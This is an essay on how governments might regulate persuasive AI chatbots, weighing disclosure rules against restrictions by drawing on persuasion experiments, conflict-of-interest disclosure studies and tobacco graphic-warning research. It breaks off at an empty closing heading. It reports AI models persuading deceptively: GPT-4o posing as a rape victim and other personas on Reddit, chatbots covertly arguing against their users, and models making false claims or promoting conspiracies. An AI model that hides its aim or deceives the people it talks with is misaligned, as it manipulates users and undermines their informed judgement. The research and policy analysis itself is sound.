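# Disclosure or Prohibition for Persuasive AI: What Tobacco and Advertising Regulation Shows

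## What can persuasive AI do, and how can a government respond?

Persuasive AI means AI systems that change what people believe or choose through what they write, say or show. Most of the evidence concerns chatbots that run on large language models, which are programs that learn to converse from huge quantities of text. A political party can instruct a chatbot to argue for its candidate, a charity can use one to ask for money, and a swindler can do either under a false name. Governments already regulate human persuaders. They make cigarette companies print warnings, keep some advertising away from children, and have banned some advertising altogether. With AI, too, a law can require the persuader to disclose something but allow the persuasion, or it can restrict or forbid the persuasion itself. Which approach makes sense depends on how strong the persuasion is and what is wrong with it.

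### How strong it is

Nearly all the numbers come from one kind of experiment. Participants read a statement, usually a policy proposal, and rate their agreement with it from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to a persuasive message or chat, or to a control group that gets no persuasion. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. An effect of 10 points means that a group that would have averaged 50 averages 60, not that one person in ten switched sides.

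*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. The chats lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points, and a chat with the same model was 41% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the person, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. Models instructed to supply facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o chat remained.

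Nine points is a lot by the standards of political campaigning. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which campaign advertisements moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that they were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Views on candidates are harder to shift than views on policies, though. In a *Nature* study described in AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, which was still about four times the effect of an average advertisement from the 2016 and 2020 elections. The same design produced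 larger shifts in Canada and Poland.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders over 18,978 text conversations, without telling the people being persuaded whether they were talking to an AI or a human. AI moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people recruited online, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and were competing for a £1,000 prize. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI average.

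The same team then measured behaviour. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and the AI about 21 pence more. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, objects that a decision about fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to real giving, which seems fair. The effects also faded: five to ten months later, the AI's 12.9-point effect on opinions had shrunk to 1.9 points, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new donation decision.

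These participants had all agreed to sit through a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) removed that condition in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, which gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's own view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread), while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question, these effects would be 1 and 21 percentage points.

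The 21 looks far bigger than the 9.4 from the British study mostly because the units differ. Figures from a similar British survey by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, imply a standard deviation of roughly 25 points on the 0–100 scale. At that spread, 0.36 is about 9 points, so the two results roughly agree. The covert effect is less than 1 point, perhaps because users who seldom bring up economic policy seldom hear the argument. A chatbot that kept raising the subject unasked might persuade more, or might just annoy people.

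### Why elections have not shown it yet

In mass politics, persuasive AI appears to be limited by how little attention voters give it. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs of AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections and found very little. When one campaign sent chatbot text messages to voters, 1.7% replied, and only 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. If everyone who replied had moved by the full 9.4 points, the average shift across all targeted voters would have been about 0.16 points.

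Tadepalli also points out that Republicans, who paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, did worse than the polls predicted. This is weak evidence, because many things affect elections and an AI-made advertisement is not a conversation. The response rate is more informative, though it comes from a single campaign's own report. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. That saving would help a campaign but wouldn't transform campaigning. The cost could fall quickly if people started discussing politics with a chatbot they already use every day, because nobody would have to pay to get their attention.

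### What a rule might be aimed at

A law can't target persuasion itself, because it would then apply to doctors and charities too. Simon makes the usual distinction that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. People who worry about persuasive AI have at least five different harms in mind, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

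The first concern is that persuasive AI can hide its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, following earlier philosophical work, hold that covert influence is objectionable because its aim is hidden. The clearest example is an experiment that researchers in Zurich ran on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers had GPT-4o write comments from anonymous accounts without telling the forum. According to Linch, the model posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and its accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. Such deception is wrong whatever the size of its effect. Someone whose assistant secretly argues against them for two months has a complaint against whoever set it up, even if their opinion moved by only one point.

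A chatbot can disclose that it aims to persuade and still say false things. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. The model could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative. In the 2025 British study, the most persuasive set-ups made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16%. Inaccuracy rose with the number of claims, but the falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion, since one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to use fabricated information. People did not reliably notice false claims either.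 In the 2026 experiments against human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had made things up.

The persuader may also exploit a weakness, such as youth, illness, loneliness or debt. The big experiments provide little evidence about this because they report averages and recruited adults, mostly through paid online surveys. A case for protecting children therefore has to rest on other evidence. The closest finding is that AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, against 5.4 among those who knew more), but everyone knows little about some issues.

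Emotional dependence builds up over months and would not appear in a nine-minute chat. Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the European Policy Centre, a think tank, starts from OpenAI's decision in January 2026 to put advertising into ChatGPT. More than 100 million Europeans use ChatGPT, a significant share of them for emotional support or relationship advice. Goutbeek argues that a company that depends on advertising gains from users who are attached to the product, find it endlessly agreeable and tell it intimate things. This incentive is real, but the argument does not show how many people are harmed.

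The last worry is large-scale influence on elections. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that power could concentrate in whoever can afford the best systems or, if everyone has them, in the companies that build them and decide which positions their models will argue. Those companies would not need a campaign to win voters' attention, because people already use their models.

Any rule against these harms must also leave room for persuasion that benefits people. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), Hopkins, Costello and colleagues had an AI talk with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The AI checked the particular claim each person had made, and confidence in those claims fell, most of all among the firmest believers. Linch cites an earlier experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the effect was still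 present two months later. These studies used the same technology as the study that promoted conspiracies, but with different instructions.

### The ladder of measures

A government can respond with rules ranging from disclosure to prohibition. **Disclosure** rules make the persuader reveal a fact but leave the persuasion itself lawful. The persuader may have to reveal that AI made an image or a text (an AI-content label), that the user is talking to a machine (an identity notice), what the system is trying to make the user do and for whom (an intent disclosure), or what harm the product can cause (a risk warning, as on cigarette packs). For example, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide chatbots to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI. It is unclear how much this notice helps. Every participant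 in the election experiments was told that they were talking to an AI, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), and the chatbots still influenced them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, however, found that disclosing the chatbot's intent roughly halved its effect.

**Design restriction** removes a persuasive feature but leaves the product on sale. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested something close to such a rule, though their aim was to find out why AI out-persuades people. Their unrestricted systems answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the team limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over debaters the team had coached for eight hours fell from 4.1 points to zero. Costello and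 colleagues instead instructed a model to give only accurate information, which sharply reduced its ability to promote conspiracies.

**Audience restriction** forbids a kind of persuasion aimed at one group, usually minors. Quebec has banned commercial advertising aimed at children under thirteen since 1980. **Prohibition** forbids a product, a practice or a kind of persuasion for everyone. Britain's Tobacco Advertising and Promotion Act of 2002 banned nearly all tobacco advertising.

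A ban on one technique or for one group falls between disclosure and full prohibition. Disclosure still lets every message reach every listener, who then judges it, while full prohibition removes the message even for adults who want to hear it. The throttled chatbot is an example of restricting a technique. It lost about 4 points of persuasive effect, but it could still make its whole case to anyone, and it still moved opinion by nearly 10 points, about as much as coached champions did. An advertising ban for children removes the entire message, but only for people whom the law already treats as less able to judge it. Both kinds of ban go further than disclosure because the lawmaker no longer relies on the listener's own judgement, either about that technique or within that group.

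Rules that fall between disclosure and prohibition also have drawbacks. A speed cap also slows a chatbot that is correcting a falsehood, an audience restriction requires age checks, and a persuader barred from using one technique can look for another. Prohibitions are also not always more burdensome than disclosure rules. A ban on a single deceptive technique may not burden an honest company at all, while requiring every chatbot to repeat a warning in every reply would burden every company that runs one.

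## How is a disclosure supposed to protect people?

A disclosure rule lets the persuader keep persuading and relies on the listener to use the information to protect herself. She has to notice the disclosure, understand it and believe it. It has to tell her something she didn't know or wasn't thinking about, and she has to see that it applies to her and not just to other people. Then she has to resist the message or act differently. If any of these steps fails, she is no better protected than she would be without the rule.

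Some people drop out at each stage, so the proportions who get through are multiplied together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of users notice a warning, 70% of those understand it and 50% of those change course. The warning then protects 21% of users (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21), though no single stage lost more than half. If 80% got through each of the six stages, the figure would be 26%. In the three-stage example, larger print might raise the share who notice from 60% to 90%, but the warning would protect only about 32% of users, because people would still drop out at the later stages.

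The residual effect is the persuasion that remains despite a disclosure. If a chatbot moves opinion by 10 points on average without a disclosure, and the protected 21% resist it completely, the residual effect is 7.9 points. This assumes the protected people would otherwise have been as easy to persuade as everyone else. People who read warnings carefully may have been harder to persuade to begin with, in which case the residual effect is larger.

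### Why a warning might work

The usual argument for disclosure draws on *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994), which proposed that people learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use, and rely on that knowledge to cope with attempts to persuade them. Someone who knows that salesmen flatter customers will discount a salesman's compliment. This knowledge doesn't help people who don't realise they are being sold something, which is why an advertisement disguised as a magazine article can succeed. Disclosing that the article is an advertisement should prompt readers to treat it with the caution they apply to other advertisements.

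A second theory, reactance, comes from the psychologist Jack Brehm (1966). People tend to push back when they feel that someone is restricting their freedom to choose. A reader who learns that a friendly blog post is an advertisement may resist it partly out of irritation.

Advertising researchers have tested these ideas many times on sponsored content, meaning paid promotion inside films, articles and posts. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) pooled 57 data sets and expressed each effect as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Disclosure helped people recognise that the content was advertising and understand that it aimed to persuade them (both about 0.26). It had weaker effects on resistance, which rose (0.11), and on attitudes towards the brand, which worsened (−0.11). For intentions,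 such as the intention to buy, the correlation was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. A lack of data is unlikely to explain that figure, since it rests on 19 data sets. The effects shrink along the chain, much as the multiplication suggests.

Recognising an advertisement mostly helped people remember the brand, while understanding its persuasive intent made them like the brand less. If that carries over to AI, telling people they are talking to an AI should protect them less than telling them it is trying to persuade them. This fits Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding that disclosing a chatbot's intent roughly halved its effect. Disclosure also did more for adults than for children and adolescents, whom lawmakers most want to protect.

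### Why it might fail

Many people never get past the first stage, noticing the disclosure. *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising*, a review of 21 studies by Boerman and Van Reijmersdal, found that awareness of sponsorship disclosures was rather low, although people who did notice them became more alert to persuasion. Noticing can also wear off through habituation, as people respond less and less to something they keep seeing. Eisend and colleagues found that disclosures damaged brand attitudes less in later years. Habituation would explain that, but so would people minding sponsored posts less. People could easily become habituated to a notice at the top of every chat, or to a warning on a cigarette pack they take out twenty times a day.

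Other people notice the warning but decide it is about somebody else. Communication researchers call this the third-person effect, the tendency to think a message or danger affects others more than oneself. Many patients accept that drug company payments might influence doctors in general, but few can imagine that their own doctor is affected. Someone who has used the same friendly chatbot for a year could easily think the same way about it.

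Two law professors, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), go further and argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that the method itself is at fault. They found several hundred disclosure statutes in just three American states and reviewed the research on whether such rules help. They concluded that success requires "an impossibly long series of unlikely achievements" by lawmakers, those who must disclose and those who receive the disclosure. One software company hid a promise of $1,000 in its licence agreement for anyone who responded, and it took four months and 3,000 downloads before someone did. A study found that about one internet user in a thousand scrolled through a site's standard terms. Even after researchers mailed patients an explanation of how health plans pay doctors, then phoned to repeat it and quiz them on it, most patients couldn't answer more than half of the questions.

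*More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2014) concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good." *Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, replies that this overreaches and ignores many situations in which disclosure does seem to work. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe nutrition labels as relatively successful. Sales of the fattiest salad dressings fell after labels became compulsory, though shoppers who cut down on one fatty food often ate more of another.

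Much of their evidence concerns long documents about complicated choices, such as loans and surgery. "You are talking to an AI" is only six words, so the finding that nobody reads the small print is a weak objection to it. The police warning that American suspects must hear before questioning is a closer comparison, because it is short and delivered in person. Between 78% and 96% of suspects still waive their rights. When FBI agents politely questioned Yale staff and students after a 1960s draft protest, every one of them waived his rights, and regretted it once he better understood what the waiver meant.

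### When disclosure made the advice worse

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked whether disclosure changes the persuader as well as the listener. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in full. The researchers assigned 147 students to be estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins after seeing each one for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator.

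Estimators earned more the closer they came to the true value. One group of advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The rest had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Some of the estimators they advised did not know about the conflict, while others saw it disclosed in a bold, underlined line right under the suggestion. The true average was $18.16.

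| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's payoff | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
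| Adviser's payoff | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure more than doubled the conflicted advisers' exaggeration. Estimators discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, but not enough to offset the added exaggeration. Cain and his co-authors offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate strategically, inflating their advice because they expect the listener to discount it. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect called moral licensing.

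The harm to estimators is the less certain half of the result. The difference in their payoffs narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and each condition had fewer than 30 people per role. Students also tended to guess too low, so inflated advice sometimes moved them closer to the truth. With disclosure, their average guess was almost exactly right, but individual guesses were so scattered that the typical error was larger than without it.

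A second study dealt with these problems by using real houses in Pittsburgh, about which people had better information, and by keeping each estimator with the same adviser throughout. The four houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. Sah, who studies conflicts of interest, later repeated the experiment, and advisers again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose. She found that disclosure had little or no effect on estimators' accuracy, but when she combined her data with the original data, estimators ended up with less money when their advisers disclosed.

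In other experiments, disclosure has reduced bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, discuss three. Koch and Schmidt found this effect when listeners got feedback and advisers could earn a reputation, Church and Kuang when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah when professional norms put the client first. Cain and Banker object that these set-ups made lying unrealistically easy to spot. In Koch and Schmidt's experiment, advisers knew a narrow range for the true value, so feedback exposed anyone who had gone outside it, whereas a real doctor or stockbroker can usually claim to have believed the advice. Cain is defending his own work, but the objection seems right to me for most advice. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, added reputation to a coin-jar experiment and still concluded that compulsory disclosure can make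 matters worse. Ismayilov and Potters, in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found neither mechanism at work. Advisers didn't expect disclosure to change listeners' reactions much, and didn't find deception more acceptable after it.

Disclosure therefore seems safest where the listener can later find out whether the advice was good. That might be possible when a chatbot recommends a hotel, but not when it recommends a candidate, because there is no correct answer to check the recommendation against. It is also not obvious who would feel licensed to give biased advice when the adviser is a machine, though perhaps the people who write its instructions would. Strategic exaggeration, however, doesn't depend on guilt. A company that trained its chatbot to persuade users who had already seen a notice would be selecting for whatever works on people who have been warned.

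### Harms that a perfect disclosure would miss

Even if everyone noticed, understood and believed a disclosure, some influence would remain, because it doesn't depend on the listener's considered judgement. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population. Each question came with a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read a warning that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggested figures pulled answers strongly in their direction, an effect psychologists call anchoring, and the warnings made no detectable difference. The students had a reason to resist, since accurate answers improved their chance of a $100 prize, but they couldn't tell how far the figure had already influenced them.

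Anchoring is a narrow effect, and most of the political persuasion in the chatbot experiments seems to work through arguments that people can weigh. Emotional attachment is more worrying, because a lonely person can know that a companion chatbot is software built to keep her talking and still dread losing it.

Disclosure also doesn't directly protect anyone except the person who receives it. A smoker who reads and believes the warning and smokes anyway has made an informed choice, but the other people in the room still breathe the smoke. Likewise, a voter may know that a campaign's chatbot is giving him slanted claims and enjoy them anyway, but everyone has to live with the result of the election. Disclosure can help these other people only if it leads the recipient to resist.

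### Pressure on the persuader

A disclosure can work even if no listener acts on it, because the persuader may change its conduct to avoid having something embarrassing to disclose. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested this with a game in which advisers told other people how many dots in a large grid were filled in. Advisers who could not avoid a conflict of interest behaved like the coin-jar advisers, overstating the number by an average of 92 dots when they had to disclose the conflict and 29 when they did not. This time, the people they advised made clearly worse estimates when the conflict was disclosed.

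Advisers could then choose whether to accept the conflict, which came with a chance of more money. Without disclosure 63% accepted it, and with compulsory disclosure only 33% did. The average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of people who got the answer right rose from 14% to 35%. Most advisers who declined gave ethical reasons. In a third experiment, voluntary disclosure worked about as well as compulsory disclosure, but listeners always found out if an adviser had chosen not to disclose.

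A company can respond this way only if it can give up what it must disclose. A chatbot maker that had to reveal that a hotel chain pays for its recommendations might drop the deal. An identity notice creates no such pressure, because the company can't change the fact that its chatbot is an AI. A company that depends on advertising revenue would find its conflict of interest much harder to give up, so its position is closer to that of the advisers who had no choice.

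Companies may also improve only what they have to disclose. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite research on public report cards for hospitals and doctors, which found that some became reluctant to treat severely ill patients because those patients would have lowered their scores. A chatbot maker that had to disclose payments from hotel chains could stop taking the payments and steer users towards its own booking service.

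## Did graphic warnings on cigarette packs change smoking?

A graphic warning is a picture of what smoking can do to the body, such as a gangrenous foot, that cigarette companies must print on their packs next to a line of text. Canada was the first country to require these pictures, in January 2001, and more than 120 countries had done so by 2021. Few disclosures are as hard to miss, and researchers have tested their effects at nearly every stage, from whether smokers look at the picture to whether they stop smoking. The pictures clearly attract attention and upset people, and they probably lead some smokers to try to quit, but whether they have lowered any country's smoking rate is still in dispute.

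### Pictures against text

Noar, Hall and colleagues (2015), in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, pooled 37 experiments, with 33,613 participants in 16 countries, that compared picture warnings with text-only ones. Pictures attracted more attention (by 0.79 standard deviations), provoked more fear and disgust (0.54) and produced stronger intentions to quit (0.54).

Two other results don't fit the idea that warnings work by informing people. Pictures did not help people remember the warning text (−0.03) or make them think smoking was more likely to harm them (0.02, from more than 14,000 participants). People became more eager to quit without changing their estimate of the danger, presumably because most already knew that smoking was dangerous.

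Warnings can teach people facts they don't know. After Canada's packs began to warn about impotence, Canadian smokers became almost three times as likely to know of that risk as smokers in the US, Britain and Australia, whose packs did not mention it (Winnall, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2019, *Evidence about the effects of health warnings*).

Picture warnings also produced more reactance (0.50). Reactance can protect the reader of a disguised advertisement because the reader is irritated at the advertiser, but a smoker may be irritated at the warning itself. Noar and colleagues could not tell whether this reactance made anyone less likely to quit.

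These experiments were also very different from ordinary smoking. In 36 of the 37, researchers questioned people immediately after they saw the warnings, often on a computer screen. None put the warnings on smokers' own packs. Only one measured smoking, and its 56 smokers did not change their habits. People's opinions about which warnings would work are weaker evidence still. Participants who saw both kinds rated pictures far above text (1.37), but the gap was much smaller (0.51) when each participant saw only one kind, as real smokers normally do.

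### Two trials on real packs

For *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (2016), Brewer, Hall and colleagues recruited 2,149 smokers in California and North Carolina. Each week for four weeks, the smokers brought in an eight-day supply of cigarettes and staff stuck labels on the packs. About half the smokers got a picture warning on the top half of the front and back, while the rest got one of the existing American text warnings on the side.

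In the picture group, 40% of smokers tried to quit for at least a day, compared with 34% in the text group. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group had gone a week without smoking, compared with 3.8% of the text group. The effect on quit attempts was similar for richer and poorer smokers and across racial groups.

Beliefs about the likelihood of harm again stayed the same, but smokers with pictures on their packs were more frightened and talked about the warnings more often (1.8 conversations a week against 1.2). *Understanding Why Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Quit Attempts* (Brewer, Parada and colleagues, 2019) used data from the same trial to look for the mechanism. The University of North Carolina titled its summary *Picture warnings on cigarette packs change behavior because they are upsetting and memorable*.

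*Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021) followed 357 daily smokers in San Diego for three months. The smokers bought their cigarettes through the study's website. One group received its usual packs, another got packs with Australian picture warnings, and a third got olive packs that were blank except for the standard American text warning. Twice a day, participants answered text messages about their smoking. Many also gave saliva samples, in which the researchers measured cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine.

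| | Brewer and colleagues | Strong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 2,149, at least 7 cigarettes a week | 357, at least 5 cigarettes a day, not ready to quit |
| Length | 4 weeks | 3 months |
| Exposure | Labels on packs for 85% of the trial, on average | About half of cigarettes came from outside the study |
| Interest in quitting, 4-point scale | Intention 2.7 with pictures, 2.5 with text | Thoughts of quitting rose by up to 0.60 with pictures, 0.34 with usual packs |
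| Short breaks from smoking | Tried to quit for a day or more: 40% and 34% | No smoking for 4 hours, in the peak week: 45% and 35% |
| Quitting | For 7 days: 5.7% and 3.8% | For 30 days: 5.5% and 4.7% |

Strong and colleagues found that pictures made smokers enjoy their cigarettes less and think about quitting more. But all three groups cut down by about two cigarettes a day, and neither cotinine levels nor quit rates differed reliably between them. The difference in four-hour breaks from smoking fell just short of statistical significance.

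The two trials conflict less than they appear to. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 1,000 smokers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in quit attempts from 34% to 40%, and about 2,000 to detect a rise in quitting from 3.8% to 5.7%. Strong and colleagues had fewer than 130 in each group. They estimated an odds ratio for quitting of 1.1 (the odds of quitting in one group divided by the odds in the other, so 1 means no difference). The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from 0.32 to 3.79. The larger trial's odds ratio of 1.53 for week-long quitting is well within that range. The smaller trial provides stronger evidence on consumption, because its results make a reduction of more than about two cigarettes a day unlikely.

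Readiness to quit probably matters too, since a shocking picture may persuade someone who is already leaning towards quitting. Strong and colleagues excluded smokers who were ready to quit, but Brewer and colleagues did not, and about 26% of their smokers had tried to quit in the month before the trial. Brewer and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in quitting may have been more likely to volunteer, and that the smokers, who reported their own quit attempts, may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

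A four-week trial can capture smokers' reaction to a new warning but is too short to show whether quitters start smoking again. Three months allows more time for relapse, but the San Diego smokers could avoid the pictures by buying ordinary packs elsewhere, which a national law would prevent. The twice-daily messages may also have hidden some of the effect, since concern about health rose in every group.

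Together, the trials suggest that pictures lead to a modest number of extra quit attempts among smokers who are open to quitting. There is little evidence that pictures change how much other smokers smoke, at least within three months.

*Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Pack–Hiding Behavior Among Smokers* (Pierce, Kealey and colleagues, 2022) shows that the picture packs in the San Diego trial also led more smokers to hide their packs. Among smokers assigned to receive picture packs, about 41% hid their packs from other people at least some of the time before the picture packs arrived, and 57% did four weeks later. A month after the picture packs stopped, hiding was back to its earlier level. Smoking did not differ between the groups at twelve months, though by then nobody had received a picture pack for about eight months.

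Hiding increased over several weeks, which suggests that smokers were not simply reacting to the pictures, since these should have been most shocking on the first day. Pierce and colleagues suspect that smokers hid their packs more as other people's comments built up. Of the 85 smokers with picture packs who answered a final questionnaire, 26 described unpleasant reactions from friends, family or others nearby, and 11 said they came under more pressure to quit. Hiding the pack may be a way to avoid the warning, but Noar and colleagues cite a Canadian study in which smokers who avoided the pictures thought about them and tried to quit as much as others did. A warning on a pack can also prompt reactions from other people, which a notice in a private chatbot conversation cannot do because only the user sees it.

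### Whole countries

If the trial results are right, the effect would be hard to detect in national statistics. About 24% of Canadians smoked in 2000. If the pictures had made an extra 1.9% of those smokers quit, as in the four-week trial, and none had started again, the national smoking rate would have fallen by about half a percentage point. Two Canadian government surveys of the 2001 rate differed by more than four points, at 21.7% and 26.0%.

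Studies have reached very different conclusions about the effect of Canada's graphic warnings. Gospodinov and Irvine's *Global Health Warnings on Tobacco Packaging* (2004) compared surveys from just before and just after the warnings appeared and found no discernible effect on the smoking rate. Azagba and Sharaf's *The effect of graphic cigarette warning labels on smoking behavior* (2012) followed the same people from 1998 to 2008 and found that the warnings reduced the odds of smoking by 13%. Another team estimated that the warnings cut Canada's smoking rate by 12% to 20% from 2000 to 2009, according to the University of Waterloo's *Graphic warning labels on cigarette packs could lead to 8.6 million fewer smokers*.

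Irvine and Nguyen (2021), in *Shock and awe or incentive-compatible harm reduction?*, dispute the larger estimates. They point out that the survey Azagba and Sharaf used had almost no interviews between January 2001 and May 2002, so the analysis in effect treats the warnings as starting 16 months late. The 12% to 20% estimate combined several surveys that asked about smoking in different ways. Irvine and Nguyen instead used monthly shipments from cigarette makers to shops between 1995 and 2005, and found no significant effect of the warnings. Irvine also co-wrote the 2004 study, so the two null results are not wholly independent, but this does not weaken the criticisms of the data.

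Price is the biggest complication, because the real price of cigarettes in Canada rose by almost 70% in the three years after the warnings were introduced. Annual sales fell by 16% between 2000 and 2003. Irvine and Nguyen assume that each 10% rise in price cuts consumption by 2%, so price alone would have cut it by 14%, leaving almost none of the fall to attribute to the warnings. But they also cite recent estimates that a 10% price rise cuts consumption by only 1%. In that case, price accounts for 7 points of the fall, and the other 9 could be due to the warnings and other changes.

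Countries adopted graphic warnings at different times, so comparing them should help show whether the warnings reduced smoking. *Global Evidence on the Association between Cigarette Graphic Warning Labels and Cigarette Smoking* (Ngo, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) compared more than 60 countries between 2007 and 2014. People in countries with graphic warnings smoked 230 to 287 fewer cigarettes per person per year than people in countries without them. When the researchers compared each country with itself before and after its warnings, which removes lasting differences between countries, the reduction shrank to 90 cigarettes and was no longer statistically significant. The effect on the share of adults who smoke was not significant in any version of the analysis.

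The estimated reduction of 90 cigarettes has a margin of error from about 204 fewer to 24 more. The average person smoked 1,487 cigarettes a year, so the result is consistent with either a useful reduction or none. The paper's conclusion that warnings "may be associated" with less smoking is generous, but "no effect" would also overstate the result.

Winnall and colleagues report that the International Agency for Research on Cancer advises governments not to judge warnings by national smoking rates, because taxes, advertising campaigns and other measures often change at the same time. The agency recommends checking whether smokers notice and understand the warnings, intend to quit, and use services that help them quit. This is sensible given how poor the national data are, but it means judging warnings mostly on the steps toward quitting where they do best.

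### Wear-out

Smokers get used to the pictures. In an Australian survey that Winnall and colleagues cite, 19.4% of smokers in 2007, the year after picture warnings first appeared there, said warnings had helped motivate them to quit or cut down. By 2016 the figure was 8.5%, even though Australia had introduced larger pictures in 2012. Some of the decline may be because the smokers who responded most to the warnings had already quit. That wouldn't explain why Australian adolescents thought about the warnings more after 2006 but by 2011 thought about them no more than before.

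*The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products* (Pang, Saleme and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 35 studies that measured responses to warnings over time, and found that warnings lost effect whatever their format. One of these studies compared Canada, which kept the same 16 pictures from 2001 to 2012, with the US, which had used the same small text warnings since the 1980s. The Canadian warnings lost more of their effect over nine years, probably because they were new at the start and Americans were already used to theirs. But they were more effective than the American text throughout.

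Alternating between familiar pictures may not prevent this. In another study in the review, Australia's two rotating sets of warnings wore out no more slowly than a single set, and the size of the warning seemed to matter more than its type. New content looks more promising, because smokers' perception of the risks rose in Australia and Canada when new warnings covered diseases that earlier ones had left out. Canada replaced its pictures in 2012 and again in 2024, when it also became the first country to require warnings on the cigarettes themselves, according to *Evaluating early implementation of the innovative Canadian policy of cigarette stick warnings*.

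### Why warnings still rank near the top

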